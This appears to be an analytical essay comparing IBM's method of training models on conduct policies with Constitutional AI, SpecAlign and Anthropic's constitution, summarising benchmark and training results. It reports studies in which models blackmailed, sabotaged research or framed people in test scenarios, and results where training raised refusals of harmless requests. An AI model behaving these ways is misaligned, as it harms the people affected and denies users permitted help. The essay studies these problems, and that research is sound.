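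Choi and colleagues also fine-tuned adapters on seven of the organisations and tested them on the eighth, a telecoms company. Correct refusals of disguised requests rose from 0% to 60–62%, with little harm to the handling of permitted requests. Unlike IBM's method, this training teaches the model to obey whatever policy is in its prompt, so a company could change its policy without retraining the model. However, a failure rate of around 40% on disguised requests is still high.

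*Beyond Single-Policy* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that 48% of 1,000 labelled cases from chatbots in use involved more than one policy. In one of the paper's test cases, a customer with diabetes asks about lunch options. The chatbot may describe the products but must not give personal medical advice, so it should answer only part of the question. The researchers wrote 900 such requests for 30 invented companies and also tested each policy separately. Five models, of which GPT-5.5 did best, made errors on 2% to 4% of the single-policy requests but on 16% to 49% of the combined ones.

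IBM's method is poorly suited to preventing or detecting such errors because each training and test question comes from a single chunk. Liu and colleagues also found that their model judge agreed with human labels 80.5% of the time when it had a list of what each answer must include and avoid, but 56.5% of the time when it had only the company's full set of policies.

### Adding a control document

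None of these benchmarks can separate the effect of a document's values from the effect of training on a large amount of synthetic text. That requires a control like the one Lowet and Kurzeja (2026) built for *Constitutional Adapters*, their study of Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. They had Claude write a fictional handbook on careful work, with one section titled "Mistakes and spoiled work". The handbook imitates the constitution's structure and tone but contains nothing about ethics, honesty or harm.

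The researchers put both texts through nearly the same pipeline, which produced about 18,000 documents and 45 million tokens from each. One difference was that they drew 40 principles from the constitution but only 25 from the handbook, because the topic of careful work offered fewer distinct ones. They then trained small add-ons for a 4-billion-parameter model, using three random seeds for each.

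The add-ons trained on the constitution made the model better at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round its safety training. Those trained on the handbook made it worse at this and less likely to refuse harmless requests, so the improvement came from the constitution's content, not from synthetic training in general. Lowet and Kurzeja also subtracted the handbook's effect from the constitution's, which strengthened the defence against attacks spread over several turns. The resulting add-ons raised refusals of harmless requests by 10 to 18 percentage points and somewhat reduced coding and tool-use scores, but had little effect on knowledge and mathematics.

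A similar control would suit IBM's experiment. The researchers could have run an office equipment manual through the same pipeline, trained another copy of Mistral on the result, and tested it on questions about the Guidelines. If that copy also beat the raw-text baseline, much of the apparent gain in alignment would be due to Mixtral's style. They could also have run a version of this control without training another model, by testing the Declaration and Guidelines models on each other's questions.

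## How the method compares with training on a constitution

Padhi and colleagues present their method as an alternative to Constitutional AI, Anthropic's technique for training models on written principles. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) introduced the technique as a way to train a harmless assistant without asking people to label harmful answers.

### Constitutional AI in 2022

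Bai and colleagues started with a model trained only to be helpful, which would assist with almost anything. They gave it red-team prompts, then had it criticise its answer using a principle drawn at random from a list of 16 and rewrite the answer to address the criticism. They repeated the criticism and rewriting four times per prompt, drawing a new principle each time, and fine-tuned a second model on the rewrites.

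In one published example, a user asks how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught. The model first gives practical tips. After one round of criticism, it advises against theft and suggests food banks instead. In the fourth round, apparently under a principle about children, it criticizes its discussion of illegality as too intense for children, though nothing in the prompt suggests that the user is a child. Bai and colleagues found that the criticisms were often inaccurate or overstated, but that the rewrites were still generally less harmful.

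In the second stage, the fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each prompt. Another model then judged which was better under a principle from a second list of 16. One principle favours the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The researchers used these judgements to train a scoring model, then used reinforcement learning to train the fine-tuned model to write answers that scored highly.

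Training on a constitution used 182,831 red-team prompts, of which people wrote 42,496 and a language model generated the rest. A model supplied all the harmlessness labels, while people supplied 135,296 helpfulness comparisons. Crowdworkers found the resulting assistants less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than assistants trained on human labels for both qualities. The test somewhat favoured training on a constitution, because the researchers told the crowdworkers to mark down evasive answers, which the older human labels had probably rewarded.

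### Correcting IBM's account

Padhi and colleagues misdescribe the 2022 paper by Bai and colleagues in two ways. They cite it for a constitution based partly on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, but neither of its two lists of principles mentions the Declaration. Bai and colleagues chose the principles for research purposes, in what they call a "fairly ad hoc" way. Padhi and colleagues also say that red-teaming then captured human feedback, but the red-teaming supplied prompts, and a model judged which answers were less harmful.

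Anthropic used the Declaration as a source for the constitution it published in May 2023, a list of principles that also drew on sources such as Apple's terms of service (Fortune, 2026). All 58 principles appear in Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023). The first eight have numbers that evidently refer to the Declaration's articles. The list also includes 15 of the 16 principles that the judging model used in 2022, most of them almost word for word.

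Article 12, on privacy, shares a single principle with the other articles from 11 to 17. The model should choose the answer that most respects people's privacy, independence, reputation, family, property and freedom to associate. The principle omits the presumption of innocence and the right to seek asylum, which are also in those articles. None of the principles cites Articles 28 to 30, so the list also lacks Article 29's rule on when the law may limit people's rights.

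Padhi and colleagues are right that somebody had to condense the Declaration by hand, and the condensed version left out much of it. Their pipeline would at least generate questions about asylum and Article 29, though it would treat each passage separately.

### Judging answers or supplying them

| | Constitutional AI (2022) | IBM's method (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Author of the text | The researchers | Any organisation, usually writing for people |
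| Source of the questions | Red-team prompts | A teacher model that reads the document |
| Source of the answers | The model in training | The teacher model |
| Role of the text | Standard for criticising and choosing answers | Source of the answers' content |
| Human labels | Helpfulness only | None |

The biggest difference is how each method uses the text. Suppose a landlord asks a chatbot how to find out whether a tenant can afford the rent, and the model drafts two answers, one suggesting opening her letters and the other asking her for a reference. Anthropic's privacy principle favours the second answer, but the idea of a reference has to come from the model. In IBM's pipeline, the teacher's prompt includes the article, and the teacher builds its answer from it.

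A model can judge answers against a constitution only if it already knows a lot about good behaviour. In 2022, Bai and colleagues found that varying the number of principles hardly changed the harmlessness scores, which suggests that much of the moral knowledge came from the model's earlier training. Every large model has learned about theft from that training, but none can work out from general principles that an IBM employee with a visa question should contact the company's immigration team. IBM's method is better suited to teaching such local facts.

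IBM's method also generates its questions from the document itself, which avoids a possible mismatch between prompts and principles that Anthropic reported in *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023). Anthropic asked about 1,000 Americans to help write a constitution, then trained one model on the public's principles and another on the company's, using the same prompts for both. The researchers call this likely a mistake, because some of the public's principles may have had little to do with the prompts. For example, a principle about being accessible to people with disabilities can affect training only if a prompt leads to two answers that differ in accessibility.

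Red-team prompts show a model how people try to misuse it, but questions like those IBM published would give it little practice refusing an employee who wants to break the rules.

IBM's method is probably easier to use as well. Its two training stages are standard and require neither a separate scoring model nor reinforcement learning. By contrast, the team behind the public constitution doubted that they could have trained their models without close help from the inventors of Constitutional AI. An early version answered "hey" by apologising for its previous harmful responses, because the training data put too much weight on harmlessness.

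*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that the public can understand and debate a constitution much more easily than the opaque choices of crowdworkers. The same is true of a published conduct policy. But both methods train the model on another model's interpretation of the text. IBM's data would be easier to audit, because a reader could compare each answer with the passage behind it, whereas a label in Constitutional AI records only that one answer seemed better under a broad principle. However, outsiders can do this only if the developer releases the data, and Padhi and colleagues published only a few examples.

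None of this shows which method produces the better model. Padhi and colleagues compared their method with raw-text fine-tuning and RAG, but not with training on a constitution. They could have written a dozen principles based on the Guidelines, applied Constitutional AI to the same Mistral model, and asked both resulting models the same questions. Without such a test, IBM's claim to surpass other techniques doesn't extend to training on a constitution. The published results can't be compared either, because Bai and colleagues measured harmlessness in open conversation, while IBM measured how well answers matched a document.

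### Anthropic's move to long documents

In January 2026 Anthropic replaced its list with a new constitution in continuous prose. Alan Rozenshtein, who interviewed its main author, Amanda Askell, for Lawfare, put its length at over 20,000 words, nearly twice that of IBM's Guidelines. The new constitution gives reasons as well as instructions because, according to Anthropic, models "need to understand why we want them to behave in certain ways" (quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Updates Claude's 'Constitution' in Response to Rising Ethical Concerns*).

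Anthropic also has Claude use the constitution to write training data, including relevant conversations, answers that reflect the constitution's values, and rankings of possible answers. The answers resemble IBM's instruction data, and the rankings resemble its preference data. Although the constitution was written for a model, Anthropic now uses it much as IBM used its conduct policy.

*Teaching Claude Why*, the study in which Kutasov and colleagues compared documents with chat data, describes one such pipeline. Software divides the constitution into sections. Claude writes and revises scenarios in which a user needs advice on a difficult problem, such as settling a copyright dispute over AI-generated content. It drafts an answer under a general instruction to behave well, then rewrites the answer to fit the relevant section of the constitution as closely as possible.

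The researchers tested the trained model in fictional situations where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. It misbehaved about 1% of the time. When they left out the final rewrite, the rate was 19%, close to the 22% they had measured before this training.

The experiment doesn't show whether the improvement came from the text, from the second attempt, or from both, because the model in Anthropic's pipeline is first given the relevant section when it rewrites its answer. IBM's teacher never revises an answer, but it has the relevant passage from the start, so the result doesn't necessarily count against IBM's method.

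Another result is more encouraging for IBM's method. In Anthropic's scenarios, the user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice, as in IBM's questions about what an employee should do. Training on this advice also changed how the model acted when it faced a dilemma itself. Three million tokens of advice worked as well as about 85 million tokens of examples that closely resembled the tests. Training a model to advise employees well might therefore also make it less willing to help them break the rules, though nobody has tested this on IBM's model.

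The quality of the explanations seems to matter. When Kutasov and colleagues trained the model on examples in which it simply avoided the bad action, misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. The rate fell to about 3% when the examples also showed the model reasoning about its values. IBM doesn't ask the teacher model for reasons when prompting it for answers.

The study is also relevant to IBM's decision to train only on questions and answers. The researchers converted several sets of documents about the constitution into chats and trained separate models on each version. The models trained on documents did better on tests of factual recall and of whether the model made things up. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that models usually learn facts from documents, and that chats full of unfamiliar facts may teach a model that the assistant invents answers. IBM could therefore have added articles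 and stories about the Guidelines to its training data. The gain might be modest, because the models trained on documents did only slightly better on open-ended questions, which are closer to what an employee would ask.

In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) found that training a model on a constitution, whatever the format, does not stop it from learning to break the constitution's rules if later training rewards doing so. Including reasons for the rules made little difference.

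### SpecAlign

The closest later method to IBM's is SpecAlign, which Wang and colleagues released in June 2026. They drew ten sets of 8 to 13 rules from OpenAI's Model Spec, a long public document on how OpenAI's models should behave. For each set, models tried to get another model to break a rule. When they succeeded, the rule-breaking answer became the rejected answer, and the model in training wrote the accepted answer with the rules in its prompt.

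This produced 277 to 720 preference pairs per set, at about four cents each. IBM generated 164,000 pairs from the Guidelines. The table gives the average compliance score over the ten sets, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| GPT-oss-20B | 0.83 | 0.92 |

Compliance rose for every model on every set of rules. Preference training also clearly contributed, unlike in IBM's experiment. Compliance was lowest with SFT alone and highest with three parts DPO to one part SFT, a gain of 0.10. A few hundred pairs built from real failures may therefore improve compliance more than a very large number of invented ones, although the two projects used different models, training settings and tests.

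Wang and colleagues also report that the models became less likely to refuse harmless requests. That evidence is weaker than it looks, because nearly all the percentages on these tests are multiples of 1/59, which suggests each test had only 59 prompts. GPT-4o-mini, a fairly small model, did most of the judging.

SpecAlign is also narrower than IBM's method. It needs explicit rules addressed to a model, so it provides little evidence about learning from stories or from a policy written for staff. Wang and colleagues criticise Constitutional AI for assuming short, abstract sets of rules, but they didn't include it among the four methods they tested SpecAlign against. They didn't include IBM's method either, and their main text doesn't mention it.

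### Can a text settle what a model should do?

*Full-Stack Alignment* (December 2025) raises a more basic objection to both constitutions and conduct policies. Text alone may not settle how a value applies to a case, or which value should take priority when two conflict. For example, clear rules protecting privacy and life can still fail to settle whether police should open a kidnapper's mail.

The methods handle such conflicts differently. Constitutional AI used one randomly drawn principle for each comparison, so the judging model never had to weigh two principles against each other. SpecAlign ranks the rules by a fixed formula, which generally puts prohibitions before encouragements and detailed rules before vague ones. The formula might therefore rank a detailed rule about tone above a short one about safety. Anthropic's 2026 constitution relies on the model's judgement and gives reasons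 meant to inform it. IBM's method has no mechanism for resolving conflicts, as IBM dropped Alignment Studio's plan to let users weight competing principles.

Padhi and colleagues concede that a text may not cover every context, and suggest further fine-tuning, for example on human preferences. This is reasonable, but it brings back some of the labelling that the method was supposed to avoid. Human labels don't settle conflicts between rules either. They make the conflicts harder to see by spreading them across thousands of separate choices, whereas in a written text a critic can point to the two rules that clash.

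A second objection is that a staff policy is written for employees, not for an assistant. One of IBM's trained models produced the warning "IBM does not tolerate the improper use or disclosure of inside information". That voice is right for a helpdesk for IBM's employees but would be odd in a chatbot for customers.

A conduct policy also omits things that an assistant needs. Several of Anthropic's 2023 principles steer the model away from implying that it has a body, posing as a medical authority or showing a desire for power. IBM wrote its policy for employees, so it had no reason to address claims about having a body. A company would therefore need to combine its policy with more general training, some of which an instruction-tuned model like Mistral has already had. A text written for models has limits too. Anthropic notes in *Claude's Constitution* (2026) that some of its specialised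 models don't fully fit the document.

### Who chooses the text

The third objection is that these methods instil whatever values the text contains, good or bad. In 2022, Bai and colleagues warned that their technique makes it easier to train "pernicious systems", and that developers who need less human feedback may release models that few people have observed. Wang and colleagues warn that SpecAlign centralises control over values, and call for outside oversight of the rules. IBM's pipeline adds no safeguard, because the teacher's task is to be faithful to the passage.

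IBM could reply that an official document, unlike most lists of principles, has already been through deliberation and formal adoption. Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan makes a similar argument in VentureBeat's *Anthropic releases AI constitution to promote ethical behavior and development*, saying that the company chose principles like those in the Declaration because they "enjoy broad agreement and were created in a participatory way".

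The argument works much better for the Declaration than for a conduct policy, which a company can adopt without asking the people the policy governs. But it is incomplete even for the Declaration. The governments that adopted the Declaration in 1948 were not deciding whether a chatbot should suggest bathroom pranks, so their agreement gives little authority to a model's refusal to suggest them. Someone also has to choose the document. Kaplan says a private company should not dictate the values that guide AI, but he also says Anthropic's researchers chose the principles.

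Anthropic's public constitution was an attempt to let the public help choose the principles. A roughly representative sample of American adults who had some familiarity with AI proposed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on them. Moderators removed irrelevant, duplicate and hateful statements, and the researchers merged the remaining 275 into 75 principles. About half of the concepts and values overlapped with those in Anthropic's own constitution.

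The researchers kept only statements that won enough support in both of the main opinion groups. They rejected a statement that put the common good ahead of individual rights and another that put individual liberty ahead of collective welfare, so the public constitution contains no position on this conflict, which divided the public.

The model trained on the public's principles was as helpful and harmless as the one trained on Anthropic's, and it showed less bias on all nine social dimensions tested. A company could consult its staff in a similar way before training a model on its conduct policy, and might learn which parts they don't want the model to follow.
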